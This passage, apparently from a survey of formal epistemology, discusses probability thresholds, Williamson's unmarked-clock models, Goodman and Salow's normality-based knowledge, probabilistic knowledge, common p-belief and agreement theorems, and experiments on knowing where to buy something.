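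These measures have the opposite weakness to credence, because they can't represent accumulating risk. However many statements the author puts in her book, she believes the whole book as firmly as the statement in it that she believes least firmly. The measures also can't represent how unlikely a particular lottery ticket is to win. If the agent treats all the tickets alike, each ticket's winning is fully possible and has rank 0, so she does not believe of any particular ticket that it will lose, whether there are ten tickets or ten million. Probabilities are also more convenient for decisions, since a bet's expected value depends on them.

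Some measures are more cautious than credence without being ranks or necessities. In *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, Bjorndahl (2025) measures the probability that a piece of evidence entails p, which is never greater than the probability of p given that evidence.

Logicians can also grade an operator by counting exceptions. Kₙ p means that p is false in at most n of the worlds that the agent's information leaves open. K₀ is ordinary knowledge, and it is factive if the actual world is always among those worlds. K₁ is not factive, because the actual world may be the one exception, and it is not closed under conjunction. "The train leaves before ten" is false in one of the traveller's three worlds, and so is "It does not leave at 9:40", but their conjunction is false in two. In general, Kₘ p and Kₙ q imply only Kₘ₊ₙ(p ∧ q). Probabilities of error add up in a similar way, but counting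 exceptions gives every world equal weight, however improbable it is.

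## Probability models that keep the truth requirement

A probability threshold usually allows false beliefs, so the simplest repair is to add truth as a separate condition. Knowledge is then true confidence, p ∧ B^θ p.

### True belief above a threshold

True confidence satisfies the truth axiom and consistency at any threshold. It also satisfies positive introspection if the agent is certain of her own credences. If she has true confidence in p, she is certain that her credence in p is high enough, so her credence that she has true confidence in p equals her credence in p, which is at least θ. She therefore has true confidence that she has true confidence in p. Negative introspection fails. The traveller whose train leaves at 9:40 lacks true confidence that it leaves at 9:10, but her credence that she has it is 0.95.

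Closure under conjunction still fails, as the lottery showed, and adding further conditions may not help. Rothschild and Spectre point out that the problem can arise even if passing a probability threshold is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. If the threshold is 0.9 and two independent truths each have probability 0.92, their conjunction has probability of about 0.85. The agent therefore can't know the conjunction, whatever other conditions she meets.

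The repair also counts too many beliefs as knowledge, including the belief that a losing lottery ticket will lose and beliefs that are true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces the problem of lucky belief to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where a jury reaches a true verdict because of a skilful speech or hearsay. Requiring high probability on the evidence instead of high confidence could exclude the jury's belief, but it would not exclude Gettier cases, such as Bob's belief that Jill drives an American car.

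### Starting from knowledge

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, reverses the order. He starts with the worlds that an agent's knowledge leaves open and calculates probabilities from them. Let R(w) be the set of worlds open to her at w. Each world has a prior probability, and the evidential probability of p at w is its probability given R(w):

Prob_w(p) = Prior(p ∧ R(w)) / Prior(R(w)).

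If all worlds have the same prior probability, the evidential probability of p is the proportion of open worlds in which p is true. Whatever the agent knows is true in all open worlds, so it has evidential probability 1. In a finite model where every world has a positive prior, the agent also knows whatever has evidential probability 1. The truth axiom holds because the actual world is always open.

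In these models, an agent therefore knows a proposition exactly when its probability is 1. This probability measures how strongly her total evidence supports the proposition. Williamson identifies her evidence with her knowledge, so the probabilities depend on what she knows and the models do not define knowledge in terms of probability. The probabilities are also distinct from her credences, because she might know something without feeling certain of it, and its evidential probability would still be 1.

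### The unmarked clock

Williamson's main example is a clock with one hand and no marks on its face. Someone judges the hand's position by eye from a distance. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely positions, numbered around the dial, and the hand is at 500. She can exclude only positions more than h steps from the actual one. If h is 10, the strongest thing she knows about the hand is that it is between 490 and 510 inclusive. Call this proposition I. The probability that she knows I follows in four steps:

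1. With the hand at 500, the open positions are 490 to 510, so she knows I.
2. If the hand were at 501, the open positions would be 491 to 511. I is false at 511, so she would not know I.
3. Moving the hand to any other position would likewise open at least one position outside I. So she knows I only if the hand is at 500.
4. That is one of the 21 positions open to her, so the evidential probability that she knows I is 1/21, or about 0.05.

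The probability is 1/(2h + 1) for a margin of h steps. As the dial is divided more finely and her eyesight stays the same, h increases and the probability approaches 0. She even knows that the probability is this low, because it is no higher at any other position of the hand.

Only the most precise part of her knowledge is this improbable, as a comparison with weaker propositions shows.

| What she knows | Evidential probability that it is true | Hand positions at which she would know it | Evidential probability that she knows it |
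|---|---|---|---|
| The hand is between 490 and 510. | 1 | 500 | 1/21, about 0.05 |
| The hand is between 485 and 515. | 1 | 495 to 505 | 11/21, about 0.52 |
| The hand is between 480 and 520. | 1 | 490 to 510 | 1 |

This is awkward for the idea that knowledge is a high grade of confidence. The conjunction "The hand is between 490 and 510, but I don't know that it is" has evidential probability 20/21. If a probability of 0.95 were enough to justify belief, she would be justified in believing this conjunction, even though it sounds as absurd as Moore's remark about the rain. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the conjunction is more probable on a dial with finer divisions.

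Williamson gives a parallel argument for rational belief, which can be false, so the truth requirement does not cause the result. It can be rational to believe that the hand is within a certain interval even when it is almost certain, on the evidence, that this belief is not rational. Both results arise because the possibilities open to the agent change with the hand's position.

Dutant and Rosenkranz object that a fixed margin gives people too little knowledge of their own limits. With the hand at 500, the observer can't exclude 501. But for all she knows the hand is at 490, in which case she could exclude 501, so she doesn't know that she can't. By the same reasoning, the only position she knows she can't exclude is the one where the hand is. Yet there are surely several positions that someone peering at a distant clock knows she can't exclude. They therefore let the margin widen as the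 hand moves away from a best position.

Williamson's more detailed model has this feature. It separates the hand's real position from its apparent one. If the two are d steps apart, the observer believes the hand is within h steps of where it appears to be, but knows only that it is within h + d steps. Suppose the hand appears to be at 500 and h is again 10.

| Real position | What she believes | What she knows |
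|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 to 510 | 490 to 510 |
| 506 | 490 to 510 (true) | 484 to 516 |
| 515 | 490 to 510 (false) | 475 to 525 |

When the hand is at 506, she has a true and blameless belief that isn't knowledge, as in a Gettier case. True confidence cannot distinguish such a belief from knowledge. She also knows, for each position from 490 to 510, that she can't rule it out. Yet when the hand is exactly where it appears to be, the probability that she knows the hand is between 490 and 510 is still 1/21.

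Williamson also uses improbable knowing to defend closure. Suppose an author knows each of the 300 statements in her book, and for each one the evidential probability that she knows it is 0.99. By closure, she knows their conjunction. If the statements are independent, the probability that she knows the conjunction is about 0.05. Williamson suggests that people deny that she knows it because they mistake a low probability of knowing for a lack of knowledge. But his model also gives the conjunction itself evidential probability 1. Anyone who thinks the usual rate of error in such books is evidence against the conjunction may find that harder to accept than a failure of closure.

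### The objection from introspection

Positive introspection fails in the clock models because the observer can know I without knowing that she knows it. Wójcik (2025), in *From Potential to Actual Knowledge*, considers improbable knowing undesirable enough to justify restoring this axiom, for three reasons.

Wójcik's first reason concerns theories on which justification is a matter of high probability. If knowledge requires justification, it seems strange that someone could know p when it is very probable that she doesn't know it. This objection is weak, because in these cases p itself has probability 1 and only the proposition that she *knows* p is improbable. Wójcik's second reason, the Moorean conjunction, is a problem for theories that set a threshold for justification, not for Williamson.

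His remaining reason concerns action. Suppose it is rational for the observer to press a button if she knows that the hand is between 490 and 510, and irrational otherwise. She does know this, but on her evidence, pressing the button is almost certainly irrational. Wójcik thinks it is unclear what she should do. Williamson accepts that she is in a predicament but holds that pressing the button is rational, and that if she did not press it, she would have an excuse but not a justification.

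Wójcik proves that positive introspection and the truth axiom together remove the problem. In finite models where all worlds have equal prior probability, an agent then knows p exactly when the evidential probability that she knows p is 1. Positive introspection makes every world she can reach in two steps accessible in one. So if she knows p, she also knows p in every accessible world, and the probability that she knows p is 1. Conversely, if that probability is 1, she knows p in every accessible world. The truth axiom makes the actual world one of these, so she knows p there.

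To make positive introspection plausible, Wójcik interprets K as *potential* knowledge, which covers what an agent could discover through a procedure within her cognitive abilities. He argues that anyone who potentially knows p also potentially knows that she does. Actual knowledge requires awareness of p as well:

E p = A p ∧ K p,

where A p means that the agent is aware of p. People need not be aware of everything that follows from what they know, so actual knowledge does not make them logically omniscient. Wójcik assumes that whatever an agent is aware of in one world, she is also aware of in every world open from it. With that assumption, his theorem holds for actual knowledge too.

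But adding positive introspection to the original clock model, with no other changes, would leave the observer knowing nothing about the hand's position. When the hand is at 500, she cannot exclude 510, and when it is at 510, she cannot exclude 520. Positive introspection would then imply that she cannot exclude 520 when the hand is at 500, and repeating this reasoning covers the whole dial. The appeal to potential knowledge does not solve this, because her eyesight limits what she knows and more reflection would not help. She could walk up to the clock, but then she would have new evidence. A defender of positive introspection needs a different account of which positions the observer can exclude.

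### Building knowledge from probability

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) offer such an account, along with one that suits Williamson. Unlike Williamson, they start with probabilities and construct knowledge from them. Their models contain a question, the agent's evidence, the probability of each answer given that evidence, and a threshold t. Goodman and Salow treat more probable answers as more normal.

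We collect answers from the most probable downwards, taking equally probable ones together, until their total probability reaches the threshold t. The agent believes that one of these answers is correct. Her knowledge leaves open the same answers, plus every answer at least as probable as the true one. The true answer is therefore always among those left open, so everything she knows is true, as the truth axiom requires. Everything she knows also has a probability of at least t.

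This version preserves positive introspection, as Robert Stalnaker favours. For those who agree with Williamson that knowledge needs a margin for error, Goodman and Salow also leave open answers that are less probable than the true one but not *sufficiently* less normal. Let τ(a) be the total probability of all answers no more probable than a. If a is the true answer, an answer b is sufficiently less normal when

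1 − τ(b)/τ(a) ≥ t.

In one example, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The question is which flip that will be, and the threshold t is 0.99. The probability of heads within six flips is only 0.984, but within seven it is 0.992, so the agent believes that the coin will land heads by flip 7. What she knows depends on when the coin actually lands heads.

| Flip on which the coin lands heads | Believes: heads by flip | Knows, with positive introspection: heads by flip | Knows, with a margin for error: heads by flip |
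|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 (false) | 10 | 16 |

This is more demanding than true confidence. Suppose the first heads comes on flip 10. The agent then has true confidence, at a threshold of 0.99, that the first heads does not come on flip 8, because this is true and had a probability of 0.996. But she doesn't know it on either version, because the first heads was more likely to come on flip 8 than on flip 10.

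For any one question, knowledge is closed under conjunction. But beliefs change in ways that AGM prohibits. Suppose someone believes that a coin will land heads by flip 7. If the first flip lands tails, which is compatible with that belief, she gives it up and now expects heads by flip 8. Goodman and Salow think this is right, since earlier flips don't affect later ones.

What the agent knows can also depend on the question. Suppose ten people each flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and t is 0.95. If the question is how many tails there will be in total, she believes that there will be between 2 and 18. If the question is how long the whole experiment will last, she believes only that there will be between 1 and 70. In the most normal outcomes, these beliefs are also knowledge. Someone can therefore know many things relative to different questions without knowing their conjunction relative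 to any one question. This prevents small risks from adding up to knowledge of something improbable.

The same dependence on questions produces mixed results for lotteries. If the question is which ticket will win, all the answers are equally probable, so the agent can't know of any ticket that it will lose. But if the question is whether ticket 1 will win, she knows that it will lose as long as this is true and probable enough. In general, when the question is whether p is true, knowing p requires only that p be true and highly probable. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that Gettier cases may make this objectionable, in which case perhaps no context supplies such questions. They leave open how context determines the question, so their account improves on true confidence only to the extent that some principle excludes these questions.

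They also mention an odd result about unequal lotteries. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets and each of a million other people holds 1,000. If t is 0.99 and the question is who will win, the agent can know that Alice will lose but can't know this about anyone else. To avoid this, they suggest that an excluded answer must also be much less probable in itself than the answer it is compared with, though they keep the simpler rule for most of the paper.

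Measurements work like the clock. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow (2022) describe Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. How much he learns depends partly on his actual weight, because he can't learn something false. Suppose the scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a pound. With t at about 0.954, he believes he weighs between 174.4 and 176.4 pounds, two standard deviations either side of the reading. If he actually weighs 177, this belief is false, but on the version with positive introspection he still knows he weighs between 173.8 and 177.

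### Knowing what is probable

In all these models, people know ordinary propositions, such as that the hand is between 490 and 510. Another way to combine truth with degrees is to put the degree into what someone knows. Moss (2018) argues that a credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. The person then knows a probabilistic content rather than a proposition. We can represent "It is at least 90% likely that the train leaves at 9:10" by the set of probability functions that give a 9:10 departure at least 0.9. *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of Moss's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the content of an ordinary belief, such as that there is life on Mars, as "nominally" probabilistic, and the content of the belief that life is likelier on Mars than on Mercury as "thoroughly" probabilistic.

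Knowledge itself does not come in degrees here. Someone either knows or doesn't know that rain is 40% likely, and she may know this without knowing that the shops are 70% likely to be open. But knowledge requires truth, and it is not obvious what makes a credence of 0.4 true, since it will either rain or not. Schimmelpfennig calls this the factivity challenge and describes Moss's answer as deflationary. On a deflationary view, calling it true that it will probably rain just means saying that it will probably rain. Schimmelpfennig accepts that this works formally but thinks it offers too little defence against sceptical arguments. She fears that knowledge of thoroughly probabilistic contents would then be rare and unstable, or even impossible.

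If "probably" referred to the person's own credences or evidence, the content would be an ordinary proposition. Moss gives an example that counts against this reading, and Beddor and Goldstein's *Mighty Knowledge* discusses it at length. Alice takes part in a psychology study and receives a letter telling her that she probably finds her friend Bert attractive. The letter is accurate, but assistants have sent fake letters with the same message to nearly everyone else. Alice now has a high credence that she finds Bert attractive, and she can know that she has it. Yet she doesn't seem to know that she *probably* finds him attractive, because she could so easily have received a fake letter.

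Beddor and Goldstein explain this with a version of the safety condition. A person knows that probably p if and only if:

1. Her credence in p is high (in their formal model, above one half).
2. p is probable.
3. In every nearby world where her credence in p is high, the probability of p in that world is high too.

Alice fails the last condition because in some nearby world she and Bert get on less well, the probability of attraction is low, and a fake letter still convinces her. The conditions also give a natural result for lotteries. Suppose Lottie holds one of a thousand tickets. She doesn't know that her ticket will lose, because it wins in some nearby world, but she does know that it will *probably* lose, because its chance of losing is 0.999 in every nearby world.

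The attitude is factive toward "probably p", written △p, but not toward p, so K △p → △p holds but K △p → p does not. The traveller may therefore have known at nine o'clock that her train would probably leave at 9:10, even though it left at 9:40. This doesn't violate the truth axiom, because she knew only the weaker content △p.

Beddor and Goldstein treat △p as true relative to a body of information, rather than simply true or false in a world. K △p → △p therefore means that any information that supports "She knows that probably p" also supports "Probably p". They illustrate this with "might". Joey has failed an exam but hasn't seen the result, and he thinks he might have passed. The examiners, who have seen it, would not say that he knows he might have passed. Similarly, a station manager who had heard about the delay at nine would not say that the traveller knew her train would probably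 leave at 9:10, though another passenger with the same timetable might say so.

Condition 3 requires a probability for each nearby world, but the source of these probabilities is disputed. Objective chance works well for Lottie, but if a coin was flipped yesterday, the chance that it landed heads is now 0 or 1. People who haven't seen the result can still know that it might have landed either way. Beddor and Goldstein could use yesterday's chances instead, but another of Moss's cases is harder to handle. A time traveller reliably tells you that a fair coin you are about to flip will land heads. You seem to know that it will probably land heads, although the chance is one half.

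Beddor and Goldstein therefore prefer to let the relevant information depend on the conversation. This fits Keith DeRose's example of John, who is waiting for the result of a test that could rule out cancer. His wife can properly say "We don't know whether John might have cancer", because the result isn't back. In another conversation she can say "We know that John might have cancer", since that is why he went for the test. They count this flexibility as an advantage, but it also weakens the truth requirement. Until the relevant information is fixed, K △p → △p does not determine whether the traveller knew that her train would probably leave at 9:10.

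## Thresholds instead of knowledge in groups

The models so far describe one agent at a time, but what people do often depends on what they think others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may still think that nobody else knows. If one of them says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

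An announcement can matter even if it tells people nothing new. Suppose two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then realises that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. So both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could reason like this, because for all she knew, the other saw only clean faces and did not know that anyone was messy.

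Common knowledge is hard to achieve when people can't speak face to face. Suppose Ann emails Bob that a meeting has moved to noon, and any email might get lost. When Bob receives the email, he knows the new time, but Ann doesn't know that he does. If he replies and the reply arrives, she knows that he knows, but he doesn't know that she knows this. Each further email that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of emails is enough.

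Inexact eyesight can have a similar effect. Ann and Bob have common knowledge of A if A is true at every world they can reach in one or more steps, where each step leads to a world that one of them cannot exclude. Suppose they both look at Williamson's unmarked clock, and each can exclude only hand positions more than ten places from the actual one. Each then knows roughly where the hand is. But a chain of steps between worlds can lead all the way round the dial, so looking at the clock gives them no common knowledge of the hand's position.

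### Common p-belief

People can have common knowledge without thinking through infinitely many levels. An event is self-evident to a group if, whenever it occurs, everyone in the group knows that it has occurred. A proposition is common knowledge if a self-evident event has occurred that guarantees its truth. The cook's announcement is such an event if everyone hears it and he never lies.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge in this definition with a sufficiently high credence. In their terms, p is a threshold, like θ in B^θ, so capital letters stand for events and propositions:

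- A person *p-believes* A if her credence in A is at least p.
- An event E is *evident p-belief* if everyone p-believes E whenever E occurs.
- A proposition C is *common p-belief* if some evident p-belief event E has occurred, and everyone p-believes C whenever E occurs.

If C is common p-belief, then everyone p-believes C, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes C, and so on. The same event E supports every level, so confidence need not fall from one level to the next as it does in a long conjunction.

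The event E must actually have occurred, but C can be false. Suppose Ann and Bob stand in full view of each other under a departure board that shows 9:10, and such boards are right 95% of the time. Whenever the board shows 9:10 in front of them both, each is certain that it does and has credence 0.95 that the train leaves then. It is therefore common 0.95-belief that the train leaves at 9:10, even if it leaves at 9:40. Common 1-belief can also be false if people give the truth a credence of 0.

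### Agreeing to disagree

Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

If the posteriors are only common p-belief, they can differ. Monderer and Samet proved that the difference is at most 2(1 − p), and Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, lowered this limit to 1 − p. When p is 0.95, the two limits are 0.10 and 0.05. When p is 0.5, Monderer and Samet's limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy, but Neeman's is 0.5.

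In Neeman's proof, Ann's posterior for an event X is a and Bob's is b, and it is common p-belief, for some p above 0, that these are their posteriors. Then there is an evident p-belief event E that meets the conditions in the definition. Ann's region is the set of worlds where she p-believes E, and Bob's region is the set of worlds where he does.

1. Throughout Ann's region, her posterior for X is a. She p-believes there that it is a, and she can't be wrong about her own posterior. So the prior probability of X given Ann's region is also a.
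2. Given Ann's region, the probability of Bob's region is at least p. This is because E has a probability of at least p throughout her region, and Bob p-believes E whenever it occurs.
3. Let x be the probability of X given the overlap of the two regions. Then a is a weighted average of x, with a weight of at least p, and the probability of X in the rest of Ann's region, which is between 0 and 1. So a is at least px and at most px + (1 − p).
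4. The same reasoning applies to b. Both posteriors therefore lie in an interval of length 1 − p.

The last two steps depend on the common prior, because it makes x the same number for both people. With different priors, Ann and Bob could have different values of x, and the proof would not limit how far apart their posteriors could be. When p is 1, both posteriors equal x.

Neeman also gives a three-state example in which the difference is exactly 1 − p. For p = 0.95, it is equivalent to drawing a number at random from 1 to 21. Ann learns only whether the number is 21, and Bob learns only whether it is 1. Suppose the number is 10. Ann is certain that it isn't 21, but Bob's credence that it isn't 21 is 19/20, because he can exclude only 1. Each of them gives probability 19/20 to the event that the number is from 2 to 20, and whenever it is, Ann's posterior for "not 21" is 1 and Bob's is 0.95.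 These posteriors are therefore common 0.95-belief, and they differ by 0.05. They are not common knowledge, since Ann can't exclude 1, and if the number were 1, Bob would be certain that it wasn't 21.

The departure board and the random number fall short of common knowledge in different ways. The board is fully public but may be wrong. The event that the number is between 2 and 20 guarantees what the posteriors are, but neither person can be sure that it has occurred. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure these shortfalls separately. A proposition A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold:

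- For each person, there is an event that she can recognise and that differs from B by at most δ times the probability of B.
- A is false in at most a proportion ε of B.

For the board, δ is 0 and ε is 0.05. For the number, ε is 0 and δ is 1/19, because the nearest event Ann can recognise also includes 1 and the nearest one Bob can recognise also includes 21. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that if the posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge, they can differ by at most an amount that depends on δ and ε. They also extend the result to people who exchange their estimates through a noisy channel.

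In Monderer and Samet's theorem and in Neeman's, people need not be certain of one another's posteriors. But if it is common p-belief, for some p above 0, that the posteriors are a and b, then they are a and b, because nobody can be wrong about her own posterior. Neeman's model also contains factive knowledge, because Ann and Bob calculate their credences from observations that are always true. If they could start from false beliefs instead, the truth axiom would no longer hold anywhere in the model.

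### What the truth axiom adds in a group

The truth axiom is a much stronger assumption about a group than about one person. Bonanno and Nehring (1995), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief*, derive one of its consequences:

1. If Bob knows that A, then A is true. (Truth axiom for Bob)
2. Ann knows line 1. (Agents know every theorem of the logic)
3. So if Ann knows that Bob knows that A, she knows that A too. (From 2, by axiom K)

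This is reasonable for knowledge. But if the operator stood for belief, line 3 would mean that Ann could never think Bob believed something without believing it herself, so she could not regard him as mistaken. The truth axiom therefore assumes both that nobody in the group is mistaken and that this is common knowledge.

A single KD45 agent automatically satisfies something like the second assumption, because she believes that whatever she believes is true. But she need not believe that other agents' beliefs are true, and in a group either assumption can hold without the other. If Ann and Bob both trust the faulty board completely, they can have common belief that neither is mistaken, although both are. Conversely, if Bob correctly believes that the train leaves at 9:10, and Ann knows that he believes this but has no opinion about when it leaves, then neither is mistaken, but Ann thinks Bob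 might be.

Common belief can also lack properties that each person's beliefs have. In *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief* (1998), Bonanno and Nehring describe a philosopher who knows that his name is spelled "Rabinowicz". Another person believes that it is spelled "Rabinowizc" and that this is common belief between them. The misspelling is not common belief, because he knows the correct spelling. But they do not commonly believe that it is not common belief, because she believes that it is. So negative introspection fails for their common belief, although it holds for each of them individually. By contrast, if each person's knowledge satisfies S5, which includes negative introspection, so does their common knowledge.

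Bonanno and Nehring ask which weaker conditions could replace the truth axiom. One is caution, which means that people believe something is common belief only if they know that it is. The person who misspells the name is not cautious. Another condition, which they call Qualitative Agreement, is equivalent to a limit on how much moderately risk-averse people could expect to gain by betting against each other. If Qualitative Agreement holds and it is common knowledge that everyone is cautious, then it is common belief that nobody has any false beliefs. Ann and Bob can satisfy both conditions when the board is faulty, so the conditions do not guarantee that anyone is right.

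A further condition is that only truths can be common belief. If this condition is also common knowledge, belief and knowledge coincide for every individual, so no one can have a false belief. Bonanno and Nehring defend Qualitative Agreement as a requirement of rationality among several people, and caution with some qualifications, but they reject the condition that common beliefs must be true. They seem right to reject it, since Ann and Bob could reason well and still be misled by the board.

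### A game in which truth matters

In the agreement theorem, a small shortfall from common knowledge allows only a small disagreement. Predictions about games do not always change so gradually. *Epistemic foundations of game theory* (Bonanno, 2012) compares the effects of common knowledge and common belief that all players are rational, under two standards of rationality.

A player's choice is weakly rational if no alternative would give her a higher payoff in every situation she considers possible. Common knowledge that all players are weakly rational and common belief that they are allow exactly the same outcomes, those that remain after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do.

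A choice is strongly rational if no alternative would give the player at least as high a payoff in every situation they consider possible and a higher one in at least one of them. Bonanno uses a small game to show that it now matters whether the players' beliefs are true. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob plays safe | Bob takes a risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays safe** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
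| **Ann takes a risk** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play safe. Both her options then give her a payoff of 1, so taking the risk is strongly rational. Bob is correctly certain that she will take it. Both his options also give him 1, and he takes the risk too. Ann ends up with 0, although playing safe would have guaranteed her 1. Both choices are strongly rational given the players' beliefs, and this is common belief between them. In the probabilistic version of Bonanno's models, believing something means giving it probability 1, so the players have common belief with the highest possible threshold.

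Common knowledge of strong rationality rules out this outcome. If Ann's attitude were knowledge, she would have to leave open the actual situation, in which Bob takes the risk. Playing safe would then do at least as well as taking the risk in every situation she left open, and better in the actual one, so taking the risk would not be strongly rational. Only the two outcomes in which Bob plays safe are compatible with common knowledge of strong rationality.

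No threshold can replace the truth requirement here, because Ann's credence of 1 meets every threshold. Her mistake would have done less harm if she had been less confident. With a credence of 0.99 that Bob would play safe, she would have played safe herself, because she would have expected 1 from playing safe and 0.99 from taking the risk.

The prediction nevertheless requires less than the full truth axiom. Trost shows that two main conditions lead to the same outcomes as common knowledge of strong rationality: at least one player has correct beliefs, and it is common belief that all players are rational, are aware of their own choices and have correct beliefs.

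If one player is right, the actual world is among those that player considers possible. Whatever is common belief is true at all of these worlds, so if it is common belief that everyone is right, then everyone is right. In Bonanno's game, Bob is right about everything, including that Ann is wrong about him. It is therefore not common belief that both players are right, and the second condition fails.

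## Knowing answers and values

Besides knowing that something is the case, people know who won a race, where to buy a newspaper or what a password is. A question such as "Who won?" is neither true nor false, so the truth axiom does not apply to it directly. But we can still ask whether someone who knows who won must have the right answer.

"Know" can take either a "that" clause or a question, and it normally implies truth with both. "Predict" also takes both, but "Jack predicted that Ann would win" leaves open whether she did, while people often take "Jack predicted who would win" to mean that he got it right. English speakers can say that Jack knows whether it is raining, but not that he "believes whether" it is raining. In 1975 Hintikka conjectured that only verbs that can imply truth take questions.

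### Why nobody "believes whether"

Egré (2008), in *Question-Embedding and Factivity*, compares several explanations of this contrast. Richard Zuber's explanation starts from the fact that "Mary doesn't believe that it will rain" usually means that she believes it won't. Zuber also assumes that "believes that" would imply "believes whether", and "doesn't believe that" would imply "doesn't believe whether". So if Mary doesn't believe that it will rain, she would both believe whether it will rain and not believe whether it will rain, which is a contradiction. This can't be the whole explanation, because we also can't say that someone is "convinced whether" it is raining, even though someone who isn't convinced that it is raining need not be convinced that it isn't.

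Jonathan Ginzburg proposed that "know" relates people to facts and "believe" relates them to propositions, and that a question can stand in for a fact but not for a proposition. The verb "agree" is a problem for this proposal because two people can agree on whether Sue left even when both are wrong, and then there is no fact they agree on.

On Egré's account, "whether p" stands for the true answer, and a verb takes "whether" only if having the attitude to p implies having it to the true answer. "Know" meets this condition because if Jack knows that it is raining, then it is raining, so he knows the true answer. "Believe" does not, since he can believe that it is raining when it isn't.

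Egré groups "regret" with "believe", since neither takes "whether". It makes sense to say that John wrongly thinks Mary has married and regrets that she is no longer single, but not that he *knows* she is no longer single. This is further evidence that "regret" does not strictly require truth.

The account has exceptions. "Correctly believes" implies truth, but "correctly believes whether" is as ungrammatical as "believes whether", so Egré applies the rule only to the verb itself. "Agree" and "be certain" take questions without implying truth, and he suggests that the prepositions in "agree on" and "certain about" help explain this. So the fact that "know" takes questions is only weak evidence that it requires truth.

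### The true answer or some answer

Spector and Egré, in *A Uniform Semantics for Embedded Interrogatives*, give a rule that covers "agree" as well. To have an attitude to a question is to have it to *some* possible complete answer, whether or not that answer is true. An older rule, from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, requires the attitude to be toward the *true* complete answer. (Kyle's proof takes one condition from each rule.)

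As with knowing whether, the two rules give the same result for "know" if knowledge requires truth. Complete answers exclude each other, so only one can be true. For example, "Ann came and nobody else did" is incompatible with "Ann and Bob came and nobody else did". Anyone who knows a complete answer therefore knows the true one. For "agree", only Spector and Egré's rule gives the right result.

Their rule implies that a verb requires a true answer with questions exactly when it requires truth with a that-clause. Spector and Egré argue that the apparent counterexamples "predict" and "tell" each have two uses with both kinds of clause, one that requires truth and one that doesn't. One can say without contradiction that forecasters predict every day whether it will rain and are often wrong. Replacing "predict" with "know" makes the sentence contradictory. And "Sue didn't tell anyone that she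 is pregnant" suggests that she is, much as a sentence with "know" would. Haziza's claim that "tell" requires truth with questions but not with that-clauses is therefore too simple.

Some languages have separate words for the two uses. In French, *deviner* ("guess correctly") requires truth with both kinds of clause, while *prédire* ("predict") requires it with neither. Hungarian has a similar pair of verbs for "tell", *elmond* and *mond*. Spector and Egré admit that they can't explain why English speakers prefer to hear "predict who" as implying success. The Javanese verb *ngêrti*, which Bondarenko describes, remains a possible counterexample to their rule.

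### A true belief beside a false one

Many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose Sue's friend Bob tells her that two nearby shops, Newstopia and PaperWorld, sell Italian newspapers, and Sue believes him. He is right about Newstopia, but PaperWorld sells only stationery. Sue knows that she can buy an Italian newspaper at Newstopia, but the linguist B. R. George thought this was not enough for her to know where she can buy one. He proposed that knowing where to buy something requires knowing at least one place that sells it and having no false beliefs about other places.

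In *Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh*, Phillips and George (2016) tested such cases by asking English speakers to rate their agreement with sentences from 1 to 7. The first two rows of the table come from an experiment with 989 people and the last from one with 161.

| Sentence | Only a true belief | One true, one false | Only a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue knows where she can buy an Italian newspaper (or a close variant). | 6.24 | 4.24 | 1.97 |
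| Sue doesn't know where she can buy one (or a close variant). | 2.84 | 3.50 | 5.66 |
| Sue knows that she can buy one at the shop named. | 5.94 | 5.64 | 2.86 |

In the last row, the sentence was about Newstopia in the first two conditions and about PaperWorld in the third. The false belief about PaperWorld made people much less willing to say that Sue knows *where* to buy a newspaper, but had no significant effect on their willingness to say that she knows *that* Newstopia sells one. So people seem to consider more than which answers she knows when they decide whether she knows where to buy one.

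Phillips and George tested whether participants were instead judging whether Sue would be useful to ask. They gave 257 people a version in which Sue wants the newspaper and Bob has the beliefs. In the stories where the two shared no language, participants thought it about equally useful for Sue to hear that Bob knew where to buy a newspaper, whether he was right about both shops or only one (3.93 and 3.46, not a significant difference). But agreement that he knew fell from 6.63 when he was right about both to 5.21 when he was right about only one.

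In a further experiment with 171 people, Sue had beliefs about three shops. Agreement fell with each additional false belief, and when two of the three were false, it averaged 3.77, just below the midpoint. George's original condition does not explain this gradual decline, because under it, one false belief is as damaging as two. Phillips and George suggest that *enough* of the person's beliefs about where to buy the item must be true, and that how many are enough depends on the context. If people set that standard differently, the averages would decline gradually even if each person's judgment were all or nothing. *Knowledge wh and False Beliefs* (Phillips and George, 2018) reports six experiments that support the same general conclusion.

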